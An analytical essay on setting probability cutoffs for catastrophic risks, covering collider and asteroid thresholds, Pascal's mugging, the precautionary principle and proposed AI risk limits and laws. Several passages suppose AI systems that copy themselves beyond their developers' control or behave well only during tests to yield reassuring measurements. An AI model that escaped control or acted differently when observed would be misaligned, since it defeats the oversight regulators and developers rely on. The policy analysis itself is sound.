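Kent mainly discusses a later scare, from around 1999, when some people feared that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter it touched until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also tried to put an upper bound on the risk using evidence from space, where natural collisions have been happening for billions of years. If those collisions made killer strangelets, the strangelets should have destroyed the Moon or visibly changed the stars.

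One group concluded that the chance of a quick catastrophe during the collider's ten-year run was below 2 in 100 million, and called this limit safe and stringent. Kent multiplied the limit by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He thought it obvious that nobody would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, and argued that a risk with the same expected toll was at least as bad. The other group's weakest limit, 1 in 100,000, allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. In an earlier draft, that group had said that an even weaker limit, about 1 in 10,000, left a comfortable margin of error.

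The first group also wrongly said that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. A risk of 2 in 100 million per decade adds up to one expected catastrophe over those 50 million decades.

These figures are upper limits, meaning the largest risks that the evidence from space could not rule out. The true risk may well have been zero. Kent points out that the limits based on the Moon assume that natural collisions would have produced an average of one dangerous strangelet in its whole history. The Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is weak evidence against a risk of that size. He recommends that officials ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly at the limit. If not, the limit alone cannot reassure them, although it may help alongside a good theoretical argument.

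This is sound advice for judging a claim that something is safe, but it would distort a cost-benefit analysis. A government that used the largest risk it could not rule out as its best estimate would overstate the benefit of every restriction, especially for the risks it knew little about.

Kent then uses British policy on nuclear waste to look for an acceptable level of risk. Operators had to keep reducing the yearly risk of serious harm until it was below 1 in a million. Kent assumes that a typical accident would kill about five people, so the policy allows 0.000005 expected deaths a year. For an accident that killed 6 billion people, keeping expected deaths at that level would require a yearly risk of about 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a quadrillion. Counting 10¹⁷ future lives as well would lower it to 10⁻²².

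The arithmetic is right, but the comparison could also be a reason to relax British policy rather than tighten the standard for colliders. At $10 million a life, five-millionths of a death is worth $50. If British policy obliged operators to reduce risks that small at any price, it was far stricter than cost-benefit analysis would support. Kent accepts that weighing benefits might justify a looser standard for colliders, but replies that physicists had called the risk negligible, which is different from claiming that the science justified it.

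Some of those involved preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from large asteroids, which is about one in a billion per year. Kent rejects this test, arguing that a company that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. This argument is stronger than his argument about nuclear waste, because one existing danger does not justify adding another. He concedes that many thoughtful people find some version of the test reasonable.

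### Asteroid warnings

The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, warns governments when an asteroid larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. More expensive steps have their own criteria. Space agencies should start planning possible missions if an asteroid larger than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting within 50 years. Countries should prepare on the ground if one larger than 20 metres has more than a 10% chance of hitting within 20 years.

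The network used its rule in January 2025. Astronomers had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 a month earlier and estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. On January 27 its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 passed 1%, and the network issued a notice two days later. The chance peaked at 3.1% on February 18 and fell below 0.01% within a week.

In a false alarm of this kind, the estimated chance of a collision normally rises and then collapses. Early observations narrow the asteroid's future position only to a long strip of space, and the chance of a collision is roughly the share of the strip that the Earth covers. If better observations halve the length of the strip and the Earth is still inside it, the chance doubles. Once the strip no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops almost to zero. Astronomers expected this pattern, so they could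 publish a frightening number and wait a few weeks for better data before anyone spent money on a spacecraft.

Astronomers can check an asteroid warning by tracking the object's orbit, but waiting for more data may not settle whether the danger in an AI acceleration warning is real. The asteroid rules still show how a government could set different probability cutoffs for different responses, starting with the cheapest. They are also based on the object's size and the time available, as well as the probability.

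The 1% cutoff would be far too high for a threat to everyone. In the running example, entirely removing a 1% risk is worth $34 trillion, more than eleven times the cost of the shutdown. The cutoff suits asteroids because most of the objects that meet it could damage a city or a region at worst, and because issuing a notice costs almost nothing. For the rare larger objects, astronomers have other measures, such as the Torino scale, which grades threats by both impact energy and probability.

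### Numerical limits for AI

In comments published with a 2025 scorecard of AI companies, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked developers to prove that they can keep the yearly risk of losing control of AI to 1 in 100 million. He thinks losing control could lead to extinction, and he described the limit as in line with what governments require of nuclear reactors. The nuclear commission's goal of 1 in 2 million a year concerns the death of one person who lives near a plant, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

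If losing control meant that everyone died, Russell's limit would allow 80 expected deaths a year worldwide. Averaged over the years to 2100, the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is roughly 5,000 times the limit, and the median AI expert's estimate of 3% is about 40,000 times. A regulator who adopted this limit and accepted either forecast would have to refuse to permit any system that carried more than a tiny share of the risk.

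That may be the intention. A limit of this kind puts the burden of proof on developers, as food law does on the makers of additives. Under Russell's limit, a company has to show that its product is safe enough, and uncertainty counts against it, whereas a break-even test requires the government to show that a restriction is worth its cost. But no amount of safe operation could demonstrate a yearly risk as low as 1 in 100 million. Developers would need a theory of why their systems stay under control that was about as well established as the physics behind the collider, and they do not have one.

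Suggested limits for shared catastrophes differ enormously. The last column shows how much removing a risk of each size would be worth to Americans now alive, if the loss of all their lives is valued at $3.4 quadrillion.

| Suggested limit | Risk of catastrophe | Value of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Compton, for the bomb tests | 3 in 1 million | $10 billion |
| Stuart Russell, per year | 1 in 100 million | $34 million |
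| Asteroid test, per year | 1 in 1 billion | $3.4 million |
| Kent, from nuclear waste policy, per year | 1 in 1 quadrillion | $3.40 |

Of the limits in the table, only Compton's is high enough for removing the risk to be worth the $1 billion cost of the reporting duty. None is high enough to justify the training hold. Anyone who uses the stricter limits to justify costly action must therefore count future lives or people in other countries, or argue that imposing a risk on people without their consent is wrong even when the expected harm is small.

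Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung examined how such limits might work in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold limits risk directly, for example by capping how far a model may raise the probability of a given amount of harm. A capability threshold is a capability that a model must not have unless certain safeguards are in place. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because risk is what people care about, but much harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advise companies to set risk thresholds, use them to work out capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

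Suppose a company accepts a yearly risk of catastrophe of 1 in a million. It judges that a model able to copy itself to outside computers would carry a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 without safeguards. The company must then use safeguards that cut the risk a hundredfold before it may use such a model. Testers can check whether a model can copy itself, but the 1 in 10,000 is still a judgement, and an error in it could make the safeguards too weak or too strict. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds, and that the thresholds should play a more direct part in decisions if risk estimates become more reliable.

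California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, regulates frontier AI without stating a probability cutoff. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The law leaves "foreseeable" and "material" open to interpretation. This wording could still count as a de minimis test in Adler's broad sense, which includes instructions that express a low probability in words. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't specify where to set them.

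The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a numerical approach. Companies can use it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from dangers including loss of control, but they may express the result in words instead of numbers. They also agree to define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and to explain which tiers they would find unacceptable. The code sets no maximum probability for any tier.

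Both regimes use an exact threshold for training computation to decide which models to cover. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ pose systemic risk. A developer can calculate this figure and an inspector can check it, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Two companies that sign the European code could still accept very different chances of catastrophe for models trained with the same amount of computation.

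## How a claimed catastrophe could justify any intrusion

If no cutoff applies, an official can use the threat of a catastrophe to justify almost any intrusion. Suppose that a US agency wants to search every home in the country for hidden AI hardware. The searches would cost $1 trillion, or about $2,900 per American, including what people would pay to keep inspectors out. The agency could reason as follows:

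1. Someone may be training an AI system at home that will end humanity.
2. Extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, worth $10²³ at $10 million each.
3. Nobody can prove that the danger is zero, so the agency assumes a one-in-a-billion chance that the searches would prevent extinction.
4. The expected benefit is 10⁻⁹ × $10²³, or $100 trillion, a hundred times the cost.

A critic might reply that the chance is closer to one in a trillion. The expected benefit then falls to $100 billion, and the searches fail the test. But the agency can also count people who might someday live on other planets, which raises the number of future lives at stake to 10¹⁸ and the expected benefit to $10 trillion. The same reasoning would let it seize phones, ban a scientific paper or detain a programmer without evidence against anyone.

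A cap on losses makes the searches harder to justify. If no loss can count for more than ten times the value of all living Americans, the searches are worth their cost only if they lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 34,000. But nobody can prove that the true reduction is smaller than that either, so the cap offers little protection if the agency may choose its own probability.

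### A mugger who has read the research

The mugger in the original thought experiment has to claim magical powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour invents one who relies on published research about existential risk. This mugger approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks for a pint of beer. He says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The brewery that makes the beer, he adds, also runs a vaccine laboratory, which is £2 short on its electricity bill, and the price of one more pint would let it finish the vaccine in time.

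Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the plague is real. If it is, he thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the rest of the story is true, so the chance that the pint saves humanity is one in a quadrillion. The mugger has brought papers estimating that ten quadrillion people could still live on Earth. On average, the pint saves ten lives.

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early from some other cause. This cuts the benefit to a tenth of a life. The mugger counts that as 200 days, although at his own figure of 20,000 days per life it should be 2,000. Either figure is worth more than a pint, and Pascal pays.

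Balfour's Pascal is easy to exploit because he counts all future people equally and puts no limit on value. A more cautious government would still be somewhat vulnerable. If it counted only the 340 million Americans now alive, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving them would be worth $3.40, which is more than the £2 pint. Leaving out future lives protects a government from large demands based on tiny probabilities, but not from very small demands, which someone could make a thousand times by inventing a new story each time.

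### The one percent doctrine

A well-known case from government involves a much larger probability. Time's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway* draws on a book by the journalist Ron Suskind. It describes how US Vice President Dick Cheney reacted to news that al-Qaeda's second-in-command had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist in Afghanistan. Cheney called the threat a "low-probability, high-impact event". If there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, he said, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". In PBS's interview *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind places the remark about two months after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when officials feared a second wave. The wording comes from Suskind's account of the briefing.

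The doctrine justifies a larger response than expected value does. Suppose that a nuclear bomb would kill 100,000 people, a loss of $1 trillion at $10 million a life. By expected value, removing a 1% chance of it is worth $10 billion. A government that treats the 1% as a certainty would spend up to $1 trillion, a hundred times as much. *When dealing with global warming, the size of the risk matters* objects that one percent is not certainty, but still favours taking such threats seriously, as expected value does. Even without treating the danger as certain, removing a 1% risk that all Americans die would easily justify the shutdown.

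The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* criticises the doctrine for separating analysis from action and making mere suspicion the standard. This matters most when the response targets individuals. If officials suspect 100 scientists, each with a 1% chance of guilt, they should expect one to be guilty. A policy that treats every suspicion as a certainty would also punish the other 99.

Treating one possibility as certain also means ignoring the others. In a workshop draft, *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, Rendall (2017) imagines a US senator deciding how to vote before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The senator thinks there is a 40% chance that Saddam Hussein has weapons of mass destruction and will probably use them, a 30% chance that he has them but threats can deter him, and a 30% chance that he has none. A senator who acts on the most likely theory votes for war, despite a 60%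 chance that war is unnecessary. Rendall thinks the senator should vote against it, though a large enough difference in the stakes could change that.

The doctrine can also contradict itself. If an invasion has a 1% chance of starting a wider nuclear war, the government must treat that war as a certainty too, so the doctrine both requires and forbids the invasion.

### Manson's comparison with Pascal's wager

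The philosopher Neil Manson found the same contradiction in some versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before science has proved the danger. Turner and Hartzell (2004) summarise his argument in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. Manson divides every version of the principle into three parts: the kind of harm that triggers it, how much people must know about the cause, and the remedy. In the version he calls the "catastrophe principle", the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require the remedy.

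Pascal's wager has this structure, with eternal suffering as the harm and Christian belief as the remedy. But a different god might punish people who believe out of fear, so belief could cause the suffering it was supposed to prevent. Manson argues that a precaution can likewise lead to catastrophe. In his example, which Rendall repeats, cuts in carbon emissions cause a worldwide depression, which brings militarist governments to power, which start a nuclear war. The story is far-fetched, but the catastrophe principle applies to any possible catastrophe, so it both requires the cuts and forbids them.

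The principle would treat the shutdown in the running example the same way. Closing American computing clusters might prevent an AI catastrophe, but it might also let a less careful developer abroad take the lead, or delay an AI-designed vaccine that would have stopped an engineered plague.

The obvious fix is to require more than a bare possibility of catastrophe before applying the precautionary principle. Turner and Hartzell warn that the more evidence the principle requires, the less it applies to the uncertain dangers people wanted it for. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* describes a similar difficulty with making exceptions for small risks. Without some exception, any increase in catastrophic risk could outweigh any benefit, but the paper proves, under some technical conditions, that two natural kinds of exception each violate a requirement that a good rule for choosing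 between risky policies should meet.

Manson's objection is decisive only if the stakes are infinite, as in Pascal's wager, or if officials refuse to consider probabilities. Rendall cites Nordhaus's warning that infinite stakes could make it rational to fight preventive wars over barely visible shifts of power in the far future. But the loss of humanity is finite, so it matters which catastrophe is more likely.

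### When opposite catastrophes fail to cancel

A government might hope that far-fetched stories for and against an action cancel out. If a shutdown is as likely to cause extinction as to prevent it, officials can ignore both possibilities and judge it by its ordinary effects. Balfour's Pascal tries this defence in a discussion of his weekly shopping. The mugger warns him that the road to one shop passes an important diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop's bright orange packaging might put some future leader in an aggressive mood.

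The mugger admires the story but points out that it does not make the two risks equal. Even the smallest difference between them is enough to decide where Pascal should shop. The same is true of the shutdown, as these invented probabilities show:

| Chance that the shutdown prevents extinction | Chance that it causes extinction | Net benefit, counting 10¹⁶ future lives | Net benefit, counting living Americans |
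|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in a billion | 4 in a billion | $100 trillion | $3.4 million |
| 5 in a billion | 5 in a billion | $0 | $0 |
| 5 in a billion | 6 in a billion | −$100 trillion | −$3.4 million |

When the government counts future lives, the shutdown is worth more than thirty times its cost under the first row's assumptions and is a disaster under the last row's. The rows differ by one or two chances in a billion, and no evidence could show which row is right. If the government counts only living Americans, the difference is too small to matter.

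Opponents of regulation can use the same trick by claiming that the paperwork for the reporting duty has a one-in-a-billion chance of delaying a vaccine that would have saved humanity. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the expected loss would be $100 trillion, or 100,000 times the duty's cost.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, make the best case for cancelling. They argue that the mugger wins by drawing attention to one remote possibility and away from the opposite one. Another stranger might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet, and Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his promise, so he can ignore both. He can't ignore the risk that the mugger will knock him out, because stepping back clearly makes that less likely. Small risks backed by evidence still count, including the slight harm that one car journey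 does to the climate.

This is a sensible rule for claims with no evidence. But it works only if officials agree that they have no reason to favour either side, and someone who wants a particular answer can usually find a weak reason. Rendall considers whether television signals might attract aliens, who could destroy the Earth or save it. The two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal, and a rational person with nothing better to go on would use "a flimsy analogy or a vague hunch". Rendall would reserve extreme caution for a few dangers with a well-understood cause, such as nuclear war, but does not dismiss the question about aliens as absurd.

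Cancelling opposing risks against each other is least useful for the main disputes about AI. A government has some evidence about both the danger of losing control and the danger of helping a reckless rival, so it has to estimate each rather than assume they balance.

### Making larger claims less believable

Another defence is to believe a claim less as its stakes rise. The mugging still works if the stakes can grow faster than the probability shrinks, and Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, explained why they can. A common way to assign a probability before seeing any evidence is to halve it for every extra bit needed to describe the hypothesis, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. But a short description can specify an enormous number. "Ten to the power of a googol", where a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros, takes only a few words, so the probability does not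 fall nearly fast enough to offset the stakes.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a stronger penalty, which Yudkowsky calls a "leverage penalty" in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). If the fate of N people depends on one person's decision, only about one person in N can be in that position. Someone who hears that they alone can save N people should therefore start by giving the claim a probability of roughly 1 in N.

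In the running example, suppose officials give a one-in-a-million chance to a claim that the shutdown would save all 340 million Americans. The expected benefit is $3.4 billion, far less than the cost. If the person making the claim then says that many more lives are at stake, officials have to lower that probability enough to keep the expected benefit below the cost.

| How credibility falls | 340 million lives | 10¹⁶ lives | 10³⁰ lives |
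|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $3.4 billion | $100 quadrillion | $10³¹ |
| With the square root of the number of lives | $3.4 billion | $18 trillion | $1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| In proportion to the number of lives | $3.4 billion | $3.4 billion | $3.4 billion |
| With the square of the number of lives | $3.4 billion | About $116 | Almost nothing |

If a warning's credibility falls only with the square root of the number of lives said to be at stake, a larger number still raises the expected benefit of acting, and 10¹⁶ lives are enough to justify the shutdown. If credibility is inversely proportional to that number, as Hanson's penalty implies, a larger number doesn't raise the expected benefit. The benefit then depends on the strength of the evidence, which in this case would support the reporting duty but not the training hold.

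Even this is not fast enough for someone who considers claims of every size together. If a claim about 10¹⁰ lives, a claim about 10¹¹ lives and so on each add $3.4 billion, the total has no limit. Hiller and Hasan's mugger exploits a similar weakness. Pascal's belief in a promise of x happy days is inversely proportional to x, so the mugger announces that 2ˣ colleagues are making the same promise. The expected value becomes infinite again. Pascal can respond by making his belief fall exponentially, but he admits that he would do so only to keep his wallet.

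A severe penalty could also make people reject true warnings. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, and his listener still refuses to believe that he can save ten to the power of a googol lives. The claim starts with such a low probability that a hallucination would always be a likelier explanation for whatever the listener saw. Later, a physicist finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. Her colleague rejects them because they imply that people's descendants could use dark energy to support that many lives, which would give people on Earth an implausible amount of influence over the future.

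The objection is weaker for more realistic numbers. If the future could hold about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, Yudkowsky puts the starting probability that humans alive so far would decide its fate at around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes about 226 bits of evidence, and a person's eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. He finds the penalty unsatisfying but knows of no better starting point than combining it with the penalty for complexity. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers being certain that the mugger is lying or mistaken, and calls such extreme confidence the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet. It concedes that lowering belief as the stakes rise would still permit some long-shot gambles.

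The greatest difficulty for a government is deciding what the penalty applies to. Whether an AI system could kill everyone depends on what it can do and how well people can defend themselves, not on how many people would otherwise have been born. If officials applied the penalty to the number of lives, the same warning would become about 30 million times less credible once they counted 10¹⁶ future people. The penalty makes more sense for a stranger who claims an extraordinary personal power to save people. A government that can order the largest AI developers to stop training already has good evidence that its power is unusual, so the penalty does little to restrain it.

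### Rights that no expected loss can override

A government could instead forbid some intrusions no matter how large the expected loss. American law already does this in part. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and a judge may issue a warrant only if there is probable cause, which means evidence about a particular place. The agency that wanted to search every home would have no such evidence, and predicting more deaths would not provide it. A cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, could justify any loss of privacy if the claimed benefit were large enough.

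Absolute limits on government intrusion are hard to defend in a real emergency. Police who hear screams may enter a house without a warrant, and health officials may quarantine a traveller with a deadly infection. Banning either would let people die to protect something less important. If an AI system had escaped its developers' control and was copying itself onto computers in private buildings, officials might not have time to apply for warrants.

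Many people therefore think that rights should give way when enough is at stake, a view philosophers call threshold deontology. But if the threshold is an expected number of lives, the mugger can meet it. Suppose officials may search a home without evidence whenever this would save at least 1,000 lives on average. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives amounts to ten million lives saved on average, so officials may search every home.

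Officials could require a minimum probability as well, say 10%. That would stop the agency, but it would also rule out an emergency inspection that removed a 5% chance that all eight billion people would die, or 400 million expected deaths. A lower minimum would permit that inspection but also more intrusions on weak grounds. The right minimum depends on how harmful the intrusion is and how easily officials can reverse it.

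Human rights law treats some rights as absolute and allows exceptions to others. The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments suspend certain rights, including privacy, during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The treaty never permits torture or slavery, even if torturing one person were the only way to prevent extinction. Defenders of the treaty can argue that an official who claims to face that choice is far more likely to be wrong or lying than right. A fanatic would answer that one genuine case outweighs any number of false ones. To resist this, defenders of an absolute ban have to hold that some acts are wrong whatever they prevent, or that permitting them would itself do comparable harm.

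Rights would help little in choosing between the three responses in the running example. The reporting duty and the training hold mainly restrict companies, and US courts already allow inspections without a warrant in some closely regulated industries, such as mining. The shutdown's compulsory inspections raise a harder question, especially if they spread from large computing clusters to private homes. But most of the shutdown's $3 trillion cost is economic, and a right to privacy does not protect people from economic losses.

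### Who gains from a warning, and who gains from dismissing it

Companies that warn about AI may profit from the rules they propose, which was Sacks's complaint about Amodei's plan. A rule that costs every developer $10 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. A warning can also make a company's product seem powerful. Others who raise alarms have interests too, since campaign groups and safety researchers need funding, and agencies may gain staff and powers.

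The incentives to dismiss a warning are at least as strong. Developers would bear much of the $100 billion cost of a training hold but only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that in money, while the deaths of all Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, 3,400 times as much. Its owners and staff would die too, but they are a tiny share of the people at risk. Officials also have reasons to delay. Voters notice the cost of a false alarm, but nobody can point to a catastrophe that a precaution prevented, and the danger may arrive after the officials leave office. NASA's managers, for example, had a launch schedule to keep when they overruled the engineers who worried about *Challenger*.

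People can also dismiss a serious warning by calling it a Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky regrets inventing the term because people now apply it to any high-stakes proposal, whatever the probability. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* criticizes people who even call it Pascalian to work on a 1-in-1,000 risk. An official who wanted to avoid an expensive decision could deliberately misuse the term in the same way.

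Bayes' rule shows how much a company's motive should affect the weight given to its warning. Suppose one company gains from issuing a warning whether or not the danger is real, so it would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% if it were not. Its warning is 1.5 times as likely when the danger is real, which raises a prior probability of 1% to about 1.5%. Now suppose another company loses money by issuing a warning, so it would warn 30% of the time if the danger were real and 3% if it were not. Its warning is ten times as likely when the danger is real, which raises the same prior to about 9%.

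A motive to exaggerate makes a warning weak evidence, but it does not usually make the danger less likely than it seemed before the warning. Pascal's mugger is an exception. Hiller and Hasan point out that someone with the power to grant endless happiness would hardly need to take wallets, so his demand makes his story less believable. Critics make a similar argument about AI companies, asking why anyone who feared extinction would keep building the technology. This argument is weaker, because a developer may sincerely believe that less careful rivals would build it anyway.

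A developer's reassurances need the same discount. Suppose a developer would call its systems safe 95% of the time when they were safe and 80% of the time when they were dangerous. Its statement that they are safe would then lower a 1% risk only to about 0.85%. A response that removed a hundredth of that remaining risk would still be worth about $290 billion, nearly three times the cost of the training hold.

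## How a regulator could set and defend a cutoff

Regulators have used probability cutoffs for decades without agreeing on a reason for them. The legal scholar Adler looked for a reason and concluded that an ideal decision-maker would not use a cutoff.

Adler's ideal official can think through every possible future at no cost and always does what morality requires. To judge an option, this official calculates

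value = P × W₁ + (1 − P) × W₂

where P is the probability of catastrophe under that option, W₁ is the expected welfare if the catastrophe happens, and W₂ is the expected welfare if it does not. As P shrinks, the catastrophe matters less, but it never suddenly stops mattering. In the running example, lowering the risk by 1.01 in a million is worth $3.43 billion, and lowering it by 0.99 in a million is worth $3.37 billion. A flat cutoff of one in a million counts the larger reduction in full and the smaller one as nothing.

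A theory of rights doesn't easily justify a cutoff, because even a very small risk can wrong someone. Adler's example is a person who plays Russian roulette on someone else, for thrills, with a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If it explodes, the player has surely wronged the victim. Adler thinks the philosopher David McCarthy's theory is better. It lets people impose a risk of death only if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm by some multiple. Suppose a factory process saves $70 million a year and kills ten people, a loss of $60 million at $6 million a life. The savings exceed the loss by too little to justify the process. If the deaths fell a hundredfold, the process might be acceptable, but if the savings also fell a hundredfold, it would be wrong again, even though nobody's risk exceeded one in a million.

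The remaining argument for a cutoff is that officials have limited time and brainpower and do not always follow the rules. Not knowing what will happen does not justify a cutoff, because expected value is a method for making decisions under uncertainty.

### Two defences and Adler's doubts about them

A cutoff can save time and money by screening warnings before full analysis. Suppose an agency receives 200 acceleration warnings a year, and a full analysis of each costs $5 million, or $1 billion in total. If a quick check of each warning costs $100,000 and ten pass the cutoff for full analysis, the total falls to $70 million.

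Adler accepts that some shortcuts of this kind must be justified but sees no good way to tell which. Saving time is not enough to justify a shortcut, since tossing a coin would save even more. To find out whether a shortcut is worth using, officials would have to compare its results with those of a full analysis, which means doing the analysis they wanted to avoid. An agency could fully analyse a random sample of the warnings it dismissed, but a small sample would probably miss a danger that is real in only one warning out of thousands.

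The time saved is also worth little compared with preventing extinction. The screen saves $930 million a year, which is as much as lowering the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 3.7 million is worth. If the screen made the agency miss a larger reduction in risk than that, it would do more harm than good.

The other defence is that a fixed cutoff restrains officials who would bend a vaguer standard to suit themselves or the companies they regulate. Adler doubts this too. Anyone can check whether a car is going at 55 miles per hour, but it is far harder to check whether an agency has estimated a probability correctly, so an official who wants a training hold can raise the estimate until it exceeds the cutoff. Words such as "highly unlikely" are no easier to enforce.

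This is a strong objection to a rule that consists only of a number. It is stronger for AI than for chemicals, because agencies at least have a standard procedure for estimating chemical risks. But a cutoff is easier to defend if the law also sets requirements that a court can check, such as having reviewers independent of the agency examine the evidence, or leaving certain future lives out of the calculation.

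### Which probability the cutoff applies to

A regulator could apply a cutoff to the probability of catastrophe itself, which forecasters already estimate. A high probability is a good reason to look for remedies. But a regulator who used this cutoff to judge responses would approve a shutdown that achieved nothing, as long as catastrophe was likely enough.

Applying the cutoff to the incremental probability avoids this, but that number is harder to estimate. A regulator who wanted to do nothing could also assume that every measure would fail.

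Adler notes that cancer rules usually look at incremental probabilities too. If a person's chance of cancer is 1% without exposure to a chemical and 1.01% with it, the increment is 1 in 10,000. This is the risk the chemical adds, and a rule would remove all of it only by ending the exposure completely. No AI measure is likely to remove the whole risk, so a regulator who copied the cancer method would overstate the benefits.

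Officials can use the overall risk to decide whether to investigate and the incremental probability to decide whether to impose anything.

### Evidence before numbers

A regulator could refuse to consider any number until a warning passes an evidence test with three parts:

- someone has stated a mechanism by which faster AI research would lead to catastrophe and which the response would interrupt;
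- the warning rests on a measurement that others can repeat;
- reviewers with no stake in the outcome have examined both.

Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, similarly argue that a precautionary rule can specify how much evidence must trigger it, ignore risks below a de minimis threshold, or do both. They were replying to critics who complained that precaution would ban everything, including an imaginary food colouring with a 1 in 10¹⁹ lifetime risk of cancer. Sweden's chemicals law of 1985 is an example of a rule with an evidence requirement, since it required a "reasonable scientific foundation" for precautionary measures. Such phrases are vague, but Sandin and colleagues point out that legislators often leave courts to interpret phrases that are no more precise.

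Someone who follows expected value strictly would object that the test penalises weak evidence twice, because weak evidence should already have lowered the probability. But the test guards against officials who choose their own probabilities.

A more serious objection is that a warning about a real danger may fail the test. AI systems that behaved well only during tests would produce reassuring measurements. Companies also hold most of the data and could keep a warning from passing by refusing to share it. For example, outsiders can refit OpenAI's published loss figures, as METR did, but they cannot easily repeat the tests, which used the company's own code.

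The full test should not apply to the reporting duty, because a government that needed repeatable measurements before it could ask for data might never get the measurements or the data. A stated mechanism should be enough for the government to require reports, which can then supply evidence for or against a training hold.

### Higher cutoffs for costlier responses

A single cutoff for all responses works badly. A cutoff of one in a million would allow a $3 trillion shutdown for a benefit of $3.4 billion, while one in a thousand would block a $1 billion reporting duty that lowered the risk by 9 in 10,000, a benefit of about $3 trillion.

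The obvious solution is to raise the cutoff in proportion to the response's cost. For example, a regulator could require a response to reduce the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in a million for every $1 billion it costs. The cutoffs would then be 1 in a million for the reporting duty, 1 in 10,000 for the training hold and 3 in 1,000 for the shutdown. Each is about 3.4 times the break-even probability, so a response's expected benefit would have to be at least about 3.4 times its cost.

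If a government counts only the Americans now alive, cost-benefit analysis already rejects any response when the probability of catastrophe is below the level at which that response breaks even. A separate cutoff changes decisions only if it is higher than that level, and it then rejects some measures that are worth their cost. The case for a higher cutoff is that regulators make predictable mistakes. Shulman and Thornley describe a "winner's curse" among AI developers, in which those who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to release a system. Regulators face the reverse problem, because the responses that look most valuable are often the ones whose benefits they have overestimated. Some people would also want a higher cutoff because the government is using force.

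There is also a good argument for the opposite view. If developers are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it, then on McCarthy's theory they should have to show that the benefits far exceed the expected harm. A government that accepted this would restrict AI at probabilities below the break-even level.

Scaling the cutoff by cost also gives people a reason to dispute the cost estimate. Officials who priced the training hold at $50 billion would halve its cutoff. Opponents who added $34 trillion to the cost of the shutdown for delayed medical advances would raise the shutdown's cutoff from 0.3% to 3.7%. Money is also a poor measure of some intrusions. Searching a few hundred homes costs little and would therefore get a low cutoff, so such searches need separate legal limits.

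### One warning or a yearly budget

A government that judges warnings separately can dismiss many small measures that would matter together. Setting the cutoff in proportion to cost removes part of this adding-up problem. Two measures that each cost $1 billion and each lower the risk by one in a million pass both separately and as a pair, so nobody gains by splitting or merging proposals. But the margin would still make the government reject every $1 billion measure that lowers the risk by 5 × 10⁻⁷, even though each is worth $1.7 billion.

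A yearly risk budget could limit the damage by capping the total risk from AI, say at 1 in 100,000. But Shulman and Thornley cite Toby Ord's estimate that AI carries a 10% existential risk over the next century, or about 0.1% a year if the risk is constant. On that estimate, AI would exceed the budget a hundredfold before any warning arrived, and the government would have to keep adding restrictions however burdensome they were.

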